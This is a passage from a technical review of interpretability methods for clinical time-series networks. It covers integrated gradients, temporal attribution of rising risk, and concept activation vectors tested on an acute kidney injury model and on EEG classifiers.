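The modified LSTM in the table uses input-cell attention. At every step, the network receives a small matrix instead of only the current inputs. Each row of the matrix is a weighted average of all inputs so far, and the network learns during training how to set the weights. A gradient can then go from the final step to any earlier input without passing through the long chain of state-to-state derivatives. When the block's position varied from record to record, an LSTM with a more conventional attention layer reached 100% accuracy but had less accurate saliency maps, while input-cell attention reached 77.6% accuracy.

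Saliency-guided training keeps the architecture and changes the training objective. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, proceed as follows for each batch of records:

1. Compute the gradient of the output with respect to every input.
2. Replace the k inputs with the smallest gradients by random values from the same input's range.
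3. Run the network on both versions and add a penalty to the training error if the two outputs differ. The penalty is the KL divergence, the same measure that FIT uses.

The penalty pushes the network to ignore inputs with small gradients, so a small gradient more reliably indicates an unimportant input. The method needs about twice the memory, and on a standard image dataset each pass through the data took 75 seconds instead of 24.

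The results for LSTMs are mixed. On three artificial datasets with an early, a middle and a late block, saliency was better for later blocks after ordinary training, and saliency-guided training removed this bias. But on a benchmark of ten artificial datasets, the precision of the LSTM's gradient maps was 0.113 below that of random scores after ordinary training and 0.119 below after saliency-guided training. With input-cell attention, precision was 0.060 above random after ordinary training and 0.118 above after saliency-guided training. In these simulations, the architecture seems to matter more than the training method. Both remedies require training a new network, and the explanations then apply to that network, so neither is much use to a hospital that already has a working model.

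### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients deal with saturation without retraining. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). Plain saliency uses the slope only at the actual input. Integrated gradients start from a baseline b, move in a straight line to the actual input x, and average the slope along the way:

IG_i = (x_i - b_i) × ∫ ∂F(b + α(x - b))/∂x_i dα, with α running from 0 to 1

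The network receives the baseline when α = 0 and the patient's record when α = 1. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) points out that plain saliency is the gradient at α = 1, where the output may already have flattened. Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole path, so it also includes the steep part. Software approximates the integral by computing the gradient at perhaps 50 points on the path.

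The scores for all inputs add up to F(x) - F(b), a property called completeness. This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, because adding up the slopes of F along the path from b to x gives the total change in F. If x and b differ in only one input, every other score is 0, so that input's score equals F(x) - F(b), which is also its occlusion score.

We can check this with creatinine at hour 4. If we hold r from hour 3 fixed and move x from 0 to 1.5, the slope of the risk averages 0.119 along the way, compared with 0.021 at the end. Multiplying the average slope by the distance gives 0.119 × 1.5 = 0.179, the same as the occlusion score. For one input at a time, integrated gradients therefore give the same score as occlusion but take far more computation.

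Occlusion and integrated gradients differ when inputs are correlated. When creatinine and urea are both high, for example, occlusion can understate the effect of each. Integrated gradients moves both from their baselines at once, and the two scores must add up to the full effect of removing both. But the path passes through impossible records, in which yes-or-no inputs such as a drug order or a dialysis catheter take fractional values, and the user still has to choose the baseline.

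In a time series, we must also decide which hours to vary. Jang, Kim and Yang, in *TIMING* (2025), describe the usual choice, which scales the whole record up from zero and gives each input at each time step its own score. Enguehard, in *Time Interpret* (2023), a software library for explaining time-series models, keeps all earlier steps fixed and varies only the last one. His scores for an hour add up to the effect of blanking that whole hour, so, like the 2020 scores, they miss the influence of earlier hours.

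Averaging gradients along a path does not prevent fading, because every gradient on the path still contains the product of state-to-state derivatives. In the linear model of Hardt and colleagues, the integrated gradient is the average of the gradients at the two ends, and both gradients contain the same power of A. In the benchmark of ten artificial datasets, integrated gradients for an LSTM trained in the ordinary way were also less precise than random scores.

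### Attributing a rise in risk between two times

A doctor who gets an alert at 8 p.m. has usually seen the patient that morning. She knows the patient was ill then, and needs to find out what has changed. Hardt and colleagues, a team mostly at Google, adapted integrated gradients to this situation by choosing a different baseline. To explain the rise in risk between an earlier time t0 and a later time t1, their temporal integrated gradients take these steps:

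1. Copy the patient's record up to t0 without changes.
2. After t0, keep every measurement at the time staff took it, but replace its value with the last value of the same test from before t0.
3. Integrate the gradient of the risk at t1 along the straight line from this record to the real one.

For example, suppose a patient's temperature is 99°F at noon, 100.1 at 1 p.m., 100.2 at 2 p.m. and 100.9 at 3 p.m. The baseline for explaining a rise in risk since 1:30 p.m. repeats the 1 p.m. reading at 2 and 3 p.m., giving 99, 100.1, 100.1 and 100.1. This is a plausible record for the patient, and the integral covers the values between the old temperature and the new one, including any fever threshold the network has learned in that range.

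Because the baseline keeps the timing of the tests, the scores leave out any effect that ordering a test had on the predicted risk. They add up to the effect of the new values, which may differ from the full rise in risk since t0. Anything that happened before t0 also gets a score of 0. In the two-unit network, explaining the change from hour 3 to hour 4 would mean comparing a creatinine of 1.5 with the earlier 1.0, and the dose in hour 1 would get a score of 0. A test first run after t0 needs a different baseline because it has no earlier value to carry forward.

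Hardt and colleagues tested the method on MIMIC-III with an LSTM that predicts death in hospital. They assumed that a doctor had assessed the patient 12 hours after admission, and recomputed the risk every two hours until hour 24. An alert went off if the risk had risen by a factor of at least 1.5 and reached at least 0.2. One intensive care doctor and two medical students together rated 40 alerts, all for patients with at least 40 new events. For each alert, they saw each method's three highest-scoring results from different tests, in random order, and rated on a five-point scale how strongly each result indicated that the patient had got worse. A result counted as correct if they chose one of the top two points.

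The researchers also tried a second task, detecting AKI that had already occurred. The label for this task depends only on creatinine and urine output, so they counted an explanation as correct if its top result was a recent value of either. The table gives the share of correct explanations, with 95% confidence intervals where the paper reports them.

| Method | Mortality alerts, top 3 | AKI detection, top 1 |
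|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.24 (0.16 to 0.33) | 0.10 |
| Gradients | 0.31 (0.23 to 0.39) | 0.52 |
| Attention weights | 0.33 (0.23 to 0.43) | 0.30 |
| Odds ratio | 0.52 (0.42 to 0.62) | 0.53 |
| Temporal integrated gradients | 0.57 (0.47 to 0.68) | 0.55 |

For mortality alerts, temporal integrated gradients clearly did better than plain gradients, which were hard to distinguish from random choice. One patient with suspected sepsis, whose risk rose from 62% to 86%, shows why. The method picked out a diastolic blood pressure of 55, a mean pressure of 74 and low urine output. Neither pressure is alarming in itself, but both had dropped after hours at 72 and 95, respectively. The raters accepted all three results as evidence of deterioration.

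The odds ratio did almost as well, scoring 0.52 without using the network. It measures how much more often a test result in a given range occurs in patients who die than in those who survive. A high score therefore shows that an explanation is clinically plausible, but is little evidence that it is faithful to the model. The link to the model is weaker still because a separate network generated the alerts, and Hardt and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations may not be faithful to those alerts.

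On the AKI task, which has a firmer standard of correctness, the advantage over plain gradients shrinks to 0.55 against 0.52, a difference well within chance for 100 examples. Even the best method put some other test first in 45% of cases. Either the scores were wrong or the network relied on related measurements such as urea, and the evaluation can't show which. It also can't show whether the method would identify a harmful drug, because the researchers allowed only about 40 laboratory tests and vital signs as explanations. They left out medications because a drug such as norepinephrine accompanies a high risk of death without causing it.

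*Delta-XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2025) offers a more general solution to the same problem. It defines a new function, the risk at the later time minus the risk at the earlier time, and applies existing attribution methods to it. For complete methods with a fixed baseline, such as ordinary integrated gradients, the change in risk then splits exactly into the scores of new readings, the changes in the scores of older readings, and the scores lost with readings that have dropped out of the model's time window. In the two-unit network, the dose from hour 1 would get a small negative score for the change from hour 3 to hour 4 because its remaining effect decays, whereas temporal integrated gradients give it a score of 0.

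Kim and colleagues' method, SWING, uses the patient's data from one step earlier as the baseline and moves through the patient's past records instead of along a straight line from zero. They compared it with 14 other methods on a MIMIC-III model that predicts whether a patient will deteriorate. Removing the 50 highest-ranked readings shifted the predicted change by 23.9 (in thousandths) with SWING's ranking, 19.6 with WinIT's, 13.4 with that of integrated gradients and 13.1 with occlusion's. The test probably favours SWING, because it replaces removed readings with the patient's previous values, which resemble SWING's baseline. Integrated gradients and occlusion scored almost the same on this measure, but removing the 50 lowest-ranked readings, which should hardly matter, moved the prediction by 33.6 with integrated gradients and 44.0 with occlusion.

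## Testing whether the network uses a clinical concept

Occlusion and gradient methods score one input in one hour. Kidney stress from a painkiller has no input of its own, so to test whether the network represents it, a researcher has to examine the hidden state, where the network combines inputs from many hours. The standard method is Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced for image classifiers. In the paper's main example, a user wants to know whether stripes matter to a network that recognises zebras. The user collects photos of striped things and some random photos, then trains a linear classifier on the network's activations to distinguish the two sets. If moving a zebra photo's activations towards the striped side raises the zebra output, that output is sensitive to stripes.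 The network needs no retraining, and "striped" need not be among its labels.

Stripes in a photo are visible all at once, but a drug reaction develops over hours or days. To adapt TCAV to hourly predictions, Mincu and colleagues had to decide which hours of a hospital stay represent a concept and how to track it from one hour to the next.

### From example patients to a direction

Their concept of kidney damage from drugs illustrates the procedure. They chose one class of painkillers, the non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as naproxen and ketorolac. The concept group contains admissions in which a patient with normal kidney function received an NSAID and then developed AKI. In the control group, patients also went from normal function to AKI, but without an NSAID beforehand. Because both groups end in AKI, the classifier can't separate them by detecting AKI itself and has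 to find what distinguishes AKI after an NSAID from AKI without one. The records don't show whether the drug caused the injury, and the rule doesn't require that it did.

The researchers then matched the groups on age, sex, length of stay, time from admission to AKI, and death in hospital. They standardised these traits, measured the distance between two patients as the sum of the absolute differences, and used an assignment algorithm to pick the controls with the smallest total distance. Without matching, the classifier might find a direction for youth if NSAID patients were younger. Matching does not control for traits outside the list, such as a recent operation.

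Next, they ran the trained network on both groups, saved the hidden state of each recurrent layer during a chosen time window, and fitted a linear classifier to each layer. A linear classifier divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary. The concept activation vector (CAV), v, is the unit vector that is perpendicular to this boundary and points to the concept side.

The supplement describes a network with 200 units per layer, which is enough for a linear classifier to separate almost any 161 patients perfectly, even if they were assigned to the two groups at random. The researchers therefore tested each classifier on held-out samples. They repeated the fit on 100 random resamples of the data, and for each resample they also trained ten classifiers with the concept and control labels shuffled. A concept counts as encoded if the real classifiers beat the 1,000 shuffled ones in both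 accuracy and AUROC, with p below 0.05.

Passing this test means that the hidden states of the two groups differ by more than chance. The difference may still reflect something other than the intended concept, and it may not affect the predicted risk.

### Three ways to build the CAV

The time window starts at a point such as the NSAID dose or 24 hours before AKI, and it usually ends at the onset of AKI. Mincu and colleagues tried three ways of turning the states in this window into training data.

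- **End point.** Use only the state at the end of the window. This assumes that the final state sums up everything that led to it.
- **Every step.** Use the states from throughout the window, each as a separate sample. In the hospital data, the researchers took up to ten hours per patient.
- **Difference.** Subtract the state at the start from the state at the end. This treats the concept as a change, and it cancels anything about the patient that stays constant in the hidden state.

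The every-step method provides several times as many samples, but hours from one patient resemble each other. If a patient's hours are split between the training and held-out data, the classifier's accuracy can come partly from features specific to that patient. Mincu and colleagues don't say whether they kept each patient's hours together.

Mincu and colleagues preferred the every-step method because its classifiers also worked best outside the window. That comparison is not entirely fair, because nobody knew at which hours a concept was present in the hospital data, so the researchers labelled every hour of a concept patient's stay as positive. For the AKI concept, this includes hours when the kidneys were still healthy. The end-point classifier classified only about 30% of the concept patients' hours as positive, and the difference classifier about 40%. The researchers suspect overfitting,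 but a perfect AKI detector would also classify the healthy hours as negative. In their synthetic data, where they knew when the concept began, the end-point and every-step methods both averaged 89% accuracy on new series.

### Presence and influence

Once the CAV is fixed, two scores use it. The concept presence score, written tCA in the 2020 study, is the cosine of the angle between the hidden state and the CAV:

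presence at hour t = (a_t · v) / ||a_t||

Here ||a_t|| is the length of the hidden state. The score is 1 if the state points in the same direction as the CAV, 0 if the two are perpendicular, and -1 if they point in opposite directions. Kim and colleagues used the same measure to rank photos of stripes by similarity to a "CEO" concept, and the top three were pinstripes.

Mincu and colleagues mostly used a lagged form, which replaces the state by its recent change:

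lagged presence at hour t = ((a_t - a_(t-k)) · v) / ||a_t - a_(t-k)||

They set the lag k to 24 hours for the hospital data. In a real network, much of the hidden state may be similar for all patients, and subtracting an earlier state removes this common part. But the lagged score measures whether the concept is growing or fading, rather than whether it is present. It also discards the size of the change, so a small change can score as high as a large one.

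The concept influence score, or conceptual sensitivity (CS), is a gradient with respect to the hidden state:

influence at hour t = ∇h(a_t) · v

The function h is the part of the network that computes the risk from the hidden state. The score is the rate at which the risk changes as the state moves along the CAV. Unlike instantaneous input gradients, the score can reflect events from earlier hours, because the hidden state retains them. Like the input gradients, it shrinks when the risk is near 0 or 1. Mincu and colleagues suggest that both scores may be most useful at an alert, when the risk crosses the decision threshold.

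For a global explanation, Kim and colleagues compute a TCAV score, which is the share of examples in a class for which the influence is positive. The score uses only the sign of the influence, so a tiny positive influence counts as much as a large one.

### The drug-exposure direction in the two-unit network

In the two-unit network, the hidden state is (r, m), and m records the drug. The CAV for drug exposure is therefore v = (0, 1), which we can write down without training a classifier.

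At hour 4 the state is (0.976, 0.729), and its presence score is 0.729 / √(0.976² + 0.729²) = 0.60. Over the four hours, the score falls from 1.00 to 0.89, 0.68 and 0.60. Part of the fall comes from the decay of m. The rest comes from creatinine, because the state turns away from the drug direction as r grows. A presence score can therefore fall when something unrelated to the concept changes.

With a lag of three hours, we compare hour 4 with hour 1, when the state was (0, 1). The change is (0.976, -0.271), and its lagged presence score is -0.27. The score is negative because the drug's trace is fading, even though the patient has had the drug and more than 70% of the trace remains in m. Anyone who read the score as a test for exposure would conclude that the patient had not had the drug.

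The influence of the concept at hour 4 is p(1 - p) × 1 = 0.223, the same as the gradient for the drug input, because a dose adds directly to m. Without the drug, the same patient's risk at hour 4 is lower and happens to be close to 0.5, where the sigmoid is steepest, so the influence rises to 0.250. An influence score measures how the risk would respond if the state moved towards the concept, so it cannot show that the concept is present. We need both scores to explain this patient's risk, and even together they don't give the number of percentage points that the drug added.

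### Two planted concepts

Before applying the method to patient data, Mincu and colleagues tested it on artificial data with a known answer. They generated 10,000 series of 100 time steps, each with ten inputs of random noise. Two concepts, C1 and C2, appear independently. When a concept begins, a wave of fixed frequency appears in its five inputs, and its label switches from 0 to 1. An LSTM with three layers of 64 units, trained to predict both labels, reached 95.3% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.927.

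For each concept, the researchers built CAVs from 100 series, using the 25 steps after the concept began. On held-out data, the every-step classifiers were 89% to 93% accurate and the difference classifiers were 70% to 76% accurate. The main text describes all these CAVs as significant, but the supplement marks three of the six difference CAVs as not significant after correction for multiple tests.

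Both scores behaved as they should. The lagged presence score was negative before a concept began and turned sharply positive when it began. For the second label, the influence of C2 became positive at the same point, while the influence of C1 stayed close to zero throughout. The result for C1 is more informative because the network encodes C1 to predict the first label, yet the influence score correctly shows that C1 has almost no effect on the second.

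The test is still easy because each concept completely determines its label, the two concepts share no inputs, and a fixed wave stands out from random noise. In a hospital record, infection, drugs and kidney failure affect many of the same measurements, and none of them determines the outcome.

### The AKI concept

The first clinical concept was AKI itself. This choice was deliberately circular. The network was trained to predict AKI, so a method that failed to find this concept would be of little use. Patients in the concept group went from normal kidney function to stage 2 AKI. Controls had no AKI and at least one normal creatinine result, and their window ended at a random hour. There were 161 admissions in all.

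The table gives the accuracy of the classifiers on held-out samples for all four clinical concepts. Guessing would give 50%.

| Concept | Training data | First layer | Second layer | Third layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AKI | End point | 91.2% | 87.0% | 80.8% |
| AKI | Every step, last 24 hours | 88.5% | 82.0% | 76.2% |
| AKI | Difference | 90.0% | 85.2% | 75.0% |
| NSAIDs | Every step, last 24 hours | 79.6% | 66.5% | 60.3% |
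| NSAIDs | Every step, NSAID to AKI | 82.9% | 70.7% | 65.7% |
| NSAIDs | Difference | 75.2% | 72.2% | 67.9% |
| Antibiotics | Every step, last 24 hours | 61.0% | 64.8% | 63.4% |
| Sex | Every step, last 24 hours | 49.5% | 50.3% | 50.6% |

All the AKI classifiers were significant. With the every-step CAV from the last 24 hours, the lagged presence score was higher in patients with AKI than in controls, and it rose over the 48 hours before AKI. In one patient whose record the researchers plotted, this score and the predicted risk both began to rise about 48 hours before stage 2 AKI. The influence score was positive at every point they examined.

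A working method should produce all of these results, but so would a direction that only separates high from low creatinine, because the AKI labels come from creatinine. The accuracy also falls from the first layer to the third, although the third is closest to the prediction. One explanation is that the first layer stays close to the measurements that define current AKI, while later layers increasingly represent the risk over the next 48 hours.

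### NSAIDs and antibiotics

The NSAID concept is a more useful test, because a doctor can act on the answer by stopping the drug. The researchers took the list of drugs from a US Food and Drug Administration classification, added two older ones no longer on it, and left out aspirin to avoid calculating doses. They trained the difference CAV on 65 patients in each group.

All the NSAID classifiers were significant, but the evidence for a distinct concept in the network is weak. The every-step classifiers were right only about 55% to 65% of the time on new patients across all their hours. The highest held-out accuracies come from the first layer, which is closest to the inputs, and the drug order is one of those inputs. The classifiers may be detecting little more than retained information about the order. That would show that the network keeps track of the drug, but not that it represents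 any kidney stress from it.

The presence score was higher just before AKI than when the patient received the NSAID. However, the difference was small, and control patients, who never took the drug, had similar scores close to their own AKI. The score probably rises because AKI is approaching. The influence score was also small and less consistent than for the AKI concept. Mincu and colleagues suggest that either the CAV doesn't represent NSAID exposure properly or the network makes little use of it, but their data aren't enough to determine which.

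In one patient who did not develop AKI, the network raised a false alarm just as the patient received an NSAID, and the presence score rose at the same time. A doctor who saw the alarm and the rising score might guess that the drug had triggered the alarm. But the researchers chose this case as an illustration, and the timing doesn't establish that the drug caused the alarm.

The researchers used antibiotics as a stand-in for infection because hospitals record antibiotic orders more promptly than diagnoses. Infection can lead to sepsis, a known cause of kidney injury. They defined the groups as they had for NSAIDs. The main text mentions 18 antimicrobial drugs, but the supplement lists 36. The classifiers' AUROCs were 0.69, 0.73 and 0.73 in the three layers, all with p below 0.001. The presence score was higher at the time of AKI than at the time of the antibiotic, and the influence score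 was positive.

The network therefore encodes something that distinguishes patients who received antibiotics before AKI, and moving towards it raises the predicted risk. It is less clear whether that something is infection, because hospitals also give antibiotics to prevent infection, and several drugs on the list, including vancomycin and gentamicin, can damage the kidneys directly. A doctor would respond differently to an infection and to a toxic antibiotic, but the CAV combines the two.

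In one plotted patient record, the presence score rose close to the AKI event, well after the antibiotic order. Mincu and colleagues take this as evidence that the score does more than detect one input. That is reasonable, because a detector for the order would have responded at once. But the late rise fits equally well with a CAV that mostly tracks worsening kidney function, as the NSAID results suggest.

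### Why the null result for sex settles little

The network doesn't receive the patient's sex as an input, but it could infer it from other entries. The researchers tested for this because the acute kidney injury (AKI) model that DeepMind published in 2019 was less accurate for women. They compared women and men who all developed AKI, using the last 12 hours before the event, the last 24 hours, or the whole stay up to it. The nine classifiers in the supplement had accuracies between 48.9% and 52.0%, none significantly different from chance.

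The classifier's poor accuracy for sex has several possible explanations besides the network ignoring it. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review of research that trains classifiers on a network's internal states, notes that researchers often take poor accuracy to mean that a property is absent or unusable.

The test may have been too weak. The supplement lists 500 samples per group, but if the researchers again took ten hours from each patient, the samples came from only about 50 women and 50 men. The main text reports a wider range of results than the supplement, with accuracies of up to 59% that were not significant. A test that can't distinguish 59% from chance would miss a moderate difference between the sexes.

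The patients were also very varied, and the differences between women and men may appear at other times or in people without AKI. Mincu and colleagues raise the first two of these possibilities, and say that one can't conclude from a non-significant CAV that the model isn't relying on the signal.

Alternatively, the network may store the information in a form that a linear classifier can't find. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained GRU networks to memorise and repeat up to nine symbols. In networks with 48 or 64 units, they could not locate the symbols in separate linear parts of the hidden state. Swapping such a part to change one symbol almost never worked, although the networks repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly. These networks stored the symbol at each position at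 a different scale, so a single direction mixes several symbols. Editing the state according to this scheme changed the intended symbol 83% to 87% of the time. Networks with 512 or more units did use separate linear parts. Memorising symbols is very different from predicting AKI, so this shows only that a recurrent network can hold information that a CAV would miss.

Other clinical models do encode sex. *Learning and DiSentangling Patient Static Information from Time-series Electronic HEalth Record (STEER)* (2023) reports that classifiers could predict sex from hospital time series and from the internal representations of models trained on them, with AUROCs as high as 0.851. The classifiers could also do this when the models had been trained for a different task. *Data Encoding For Healthcare Data Democratisation and Information Leakage Prevention* (2023) reports that classifiers could predict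 gender from the second-to-last layer of models trained to predict death or respiratory failure on MIMIC-III, the database used in the 2020 study. Given these results, it seems more likely that the 2020 test failed to detect the information than that the network lacked it.

A model can still be unfair even if its hidden state contains no information about sex. Women have less muscle than men on average and therefore produce less creatinine, so the same creatinine result can indicate worse kidney function in a woman than in a man. A network without information about sex would treat the two results alike and might underestimate the woman's risk. A hospital should check for this problem by directly comparing the accuracy of the predictions for women and men.

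### Concepts that the network encodes but does not use

A positive result can also mislead, because networks retain information that plays no part in their output. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) describes an extreme case, in which a language network encoded a property that the researchers had distributed at random, with no relation to the task. The influence score is supposed to deal with this by measuring the effect on the output, but it does so imperfectly.

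In *Best of both worlds* (2021), a follow-up by several members of the 2020 team, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues constructed a case in which the standard TCAV score fails. They trained a network on images of red or green bars to predict whether each bar was horizontal or vertical. Colour was unrelated to orientation, and the network classified every test image correctly. Yet its layers also encoded colour, and the TCAV score for colour was significant in two of the three. The influence scores for colour were small, but TCAV counts only their signs, so small values that happen to share a sign look like a consistent effect.

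Their remedy is integrated conceptual sensitivity, which applies the idea of integrated gradients to the hidden state. It multiplies the average influence between a baseline state and the actual state by the distance between them in the direction of the CAV. If the baseline is the actual state with its component along the CAV removed, the score has a simple form:

integrated influence = h(a) - h(a without the concept)

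This is occlusion applied to a concept. In the two-unit network, removing the drug direction from the hour-4 state sets m to 0 and lowers the risk by 0.176, as much as deleting the dose from the record and rerunning the network does. For the patient without the drug, there is nothing to remove, so the score is 0. The integrated score thus combines presence and influence, which the two original scores measure separately.

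In the test with coloured bars, the new score was close to 0 for colour and about 50 percentage points, up or down, for orientation. Schrouff and colleagues also had 78 machine-learning researchers and practitioners guess whether an image network would label a picture as a zebra. Participants were right 69% of the time with no explanation, 65% with global concept scores, and 82% when they also saw the scores for the individual picture. All of these tests used images. In a clinical network, removing a concept from the hidden state could leave a state that no real patient produces, just as occlusion can leave an impossible set of test results.

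### Defining concepts for brain recordings

The quality of a concept test depends on its examples, and an electronic record offers only indirect ones, such as a drug order used as a sign of infection. Researchers have more options for examples with electroencephalography (EEG), which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. Brenner, Knispel and colleagues (2024) tried three of them in *Concept-based AI interpretability in physiological time-series data*. Their convolutional network, which has no running hidden state, classifies one-minute recordings as normal or abnormal with 85.1% accuracy.

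**Event labels.** The researchers cut their examples from a public set of recordings in which specialists had marked where six kinds of event occur. Three are signs of epilepsy or related disorders: spikes and sharp waves, and two types of repeated discharge. The other three, eye movements, technical artefacts and background activity, can occur in anyone. The researchers did the same with recordings from 45 patients at their own hospital in Aachen. An epilepsy specialist had labelled these, but the labels did not include the two types of repeated discharge.

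**Frequency bands.** Doctors divide EEG activity into bands, from slow delta waves to fast gamma waves. For each band, the researchers made one set of examples by filtering real recordings to leave only that band, and another by generating sine waves with added noise and distortion.

**Metadata.** They grouped recordings by the patient's sex, and by age as 60 and over or 30 and under.

The researchers used 75 samples for each concept, a third of them for validation, and trained the CAVs 100 times with different random samples. They report TCAV scores for the last four layers. A TCAV score is the share of abnormal recordings for which moving towards the concept raises the "abnormal" output.

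The event labels gave the clearest results. All three epilepsy-related concepts had significant scores in all four layers, and spikes and sharp waves were again significant in all four with the Aachen recordings. The harmless events had no significant influence in the earlier layers, but a few had high scores in the last ones. Among the frequency bands, theta and delta were significant with both filtered and artificial examples. Theta waves are slow, accompany drowsiness and can be abnormal in someone awake. When the researchers compared the bands with one another instead of with random recordings, theta remained significant in every layer but delta did not, and some other bands had high scores. The choice of controls therefore affects the scores even when the concept examples stay the same.

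Sex again had no significant influence, while age did in some layers. Both results are weak evidence, because the classifiers could barely distinguish men from women or old from young. Brenner and colleagues tested whether the TCAV scores differed from those of random controls, but not whether the classifiers beat chance. They recommend a permutation test like that of Schrouff and colleagues for future work. The age result would probably not have passed such a test.

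Madsen, Lehn-Schiøler and colleagues (2023), in *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model*, had earlier used some of the same event labels for a seizure-detection network, and also found a positive influence for both types of repeated discharge. Their examples were fixed 60-second windows. Brenner and colleagues object that such a window can contain several different events, most of them much shorter than a minute. Windows in hospital records have the same problem, because many things besides the drug's effect can happen in the 24 hours before AKI.

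Madsen and colleagues also defined concepts by combining a frequency band with a brain region. In a network that recognises movement of the left fist, alpha activity in the right motor cortex had a positive influence in all five layers they tested. This matches the anatomy, since the right side of the brain controls the left hand. The primary visual cortex had no significant influence in any layer, but two other visual areas did in the last layer, possibly because participants moved in response to a visual cue.

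Of the methods used for EEG, artificial examples would be the hardest to transfer to the kidney model. A sine wave reasonably imitates one brain rhythm, but an artificial infection would need believable values for dozens of related tests, drugs and vital signs over several days. Expert event labels are more promising. If doctors read the charts and marked the admissions in which an NSAID probably caused the injury, the concept would match its name much more closely. Mincu and colleagues planned a clinical review of this kind.

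### Finding concepts without choosing them first

More recent work reverses the procedure by extracting recurring patterns from the hidden states and naming them afterwards. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) does this for models that predict death, readmission or a long stay from 48 hours of MIMIC data. The method uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the first network's hidden states from a dictionary of 1,280 patterns, using only a few of them for each patient. Each pattern involves a limited set of measurements and up to four time periods. A language model then labels the patterns from example patients.

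Some of the patterns linked to high mortality correspond to respiratory failure or to shock that requires drugs to maintain blood pressure. Four clinicians rated the plausibility of 30 of the labels, with average scores of 4.07 to 4.40 out of 5. Yeo and colleagues also tested the patterns' influence by deleting them from the reconstructed states. Deleting the highest-ranked patterns first changed the predictions more than deleting them in random order, so the ranking reflects what the model uses. When they retrained the whole system, the measurements in matching patterns overlapped by 77%.

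This avoids the risk that a researcher keeps adjusting the example patients until the expected concept appears, which Mincu and colleagues acknowledge in their own method. But a doctor who wants to know whether the model has registered an NSAID gets an answer only if one of the 1,280 patterns represents it. With a CAV, she can test for the drug directly if there are enough suitable patients to define the CAV.

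## Comparing feature scores and concept scores on the same predictions

Mincu and colleagues applied occlusion and gradients to the same kidney-injury model they used to test their concepts. They compared the techniques' scores across the whole test set and for one patient at the hour of an antibiotic order. They aimed to show how the techniques differ, and they don't recommend one over another.

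### The two global rankings

For each method, the researchers printed the 15 inputs with the highest average scores. The table gives the first six. They normalised only the gradients, so the two columns of scores are not on the same scale.

| Rank | Occlusion | Score | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warming blanket (Bair hugger), presence | 0.0193 | Renal vitamin (Nephrocaps), presence | 0.0148 |
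| 2 | Inhaled nitric oxide level, presence | 0.0177 | Sulfamethoxazole/trimethoprim, an antibiotic, presence | 0.0042 |
| 3 | Nitric oxide tank pressure, presence | 0.0176 | Admission field called "domain" | 0.0038 |
| 4 | Urea nitrogen test, presence | 0.0132 | Creatinine, value | 0.0036 |
| 5 | Dialysis access by catheter, presence | 0.0127 | Nafcillin, an antibiotic, presence | 0.0035 |
| 6 | Peritoneal dialysis, presence | 0.0120 | "System integrity: clots present", presence | 0.0034 |

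The occlusion and gradient lists share none of the model's 70,770 inputs, although Mincu and colleagues name urea nitrogen and creatinine as the main overlap. Urea nitrogen is fourth and twelfth in the occlusion list but is not among the 15 gradient entries. Creatinine is in both lists, but as different inputs: occlusion ranks its presence indicator ninth, and gradients rank its value fourth. They also single out nafcillin as a drug from their antibiotics concept, but sulfamethoxazole/trimethoprim, three places higher, belongs to that concept too.

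The lists also contain different kinds of input. Nine of the 15 gradient entries are drug orders, while the occlusion list consists of 12 bedside chart entries and three laboratory inputs. The sign of the scores may partly explain this difference. The researchers took absolute values of the gradients but don't mention doing so for occlusion. If they averaged signed occlusion scores, a drug order that lowers the predicted risk could rank near the top of the gradient list but not the occlusion list.

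The occlusion and gradient lists share no inputs, but both contain items related to dialysis. Three occlusion entries describe it (the catheter, the peritoneal method and an access site in the abdomen). The gradient list contains heparin for haemodialysis and Nephrocaps, a vitamin for people with kidney failure, and its entries for clots and hourly heparin dose probably also come from dialysis charts. Both rankings suggest that the model responds to signs of existing kidney disease, but a reader has to infer this from scattered items.

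Mincu and colleagues found it reassuring that tests so close to the definition of AKI ranked high, but noted that a doctor can't act on them because they are not the cause of the injury. In a footnote at this point in the paper, they warn that sparse data with mixed input types could affect the rankings themselves. One reason to take this warning seriously is that presence indicators fill 14 of the 15 places in the occlusion list and 12 in the gradient list, although 45% of the model's inputs are numerical.

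### One patient at the hour of an antibiotic

The patient-level lists contain ten inputs each, and again they share none. The occlusion list includes both the presence indicator and the value for urine output, potassium chloride and sodium fluoride. Its other entries are systolic blood pressure, a bicarbonate solution, a stool softener and, although the study excluded children, a neonatal syringe. The gradient list contains the antibiotic vancomycin, heart rate, respiratory rate, a sedative, two laxatives, calcium gluconate, two infusion fluids and a note about family safety measures.

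Mincu and colleagues observe that vancomycin, heart rate and respiratory rate can all relate to infection, and that occlusion left out the antibiotic. This is weak evidence that the gradient list is better, because the predicted risk was low at that hour and the researchers printed the names without the scores. If no input changed the risk much, both methods were ranking very small numbers, and a laxative could easily rank above a vital sign.

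The presence score for the antibiotics concept rose close to the AKI event, not when the patient received the antibiotic. The feature lists explain the prediction at the hour the patient received the drug, and the researchers printed none for the later hours when the concept score rose, so the rise is not a third, conflicting explanation of the same prediction. At the hour of the antibiotic, occlusion and the concept score are compatible, since neither gives the drug much weight.

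### How an input gradient relates to concept influence

The gradient score and the concept influence score share most of their calculation. If we hold the previous state fixed, a small change in input i moves the current state in the direction

u_i = ∂a_t / ∂x_(i,t)

This is a vector with one number for each unit of the hidden state. By the chain rule, which Ismail and colleagues apply in the same way to the last time step, the two scores are

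gradient of input i = ∇h(a_t) · u_i

influence of the concept = ∇h(a_t) · v

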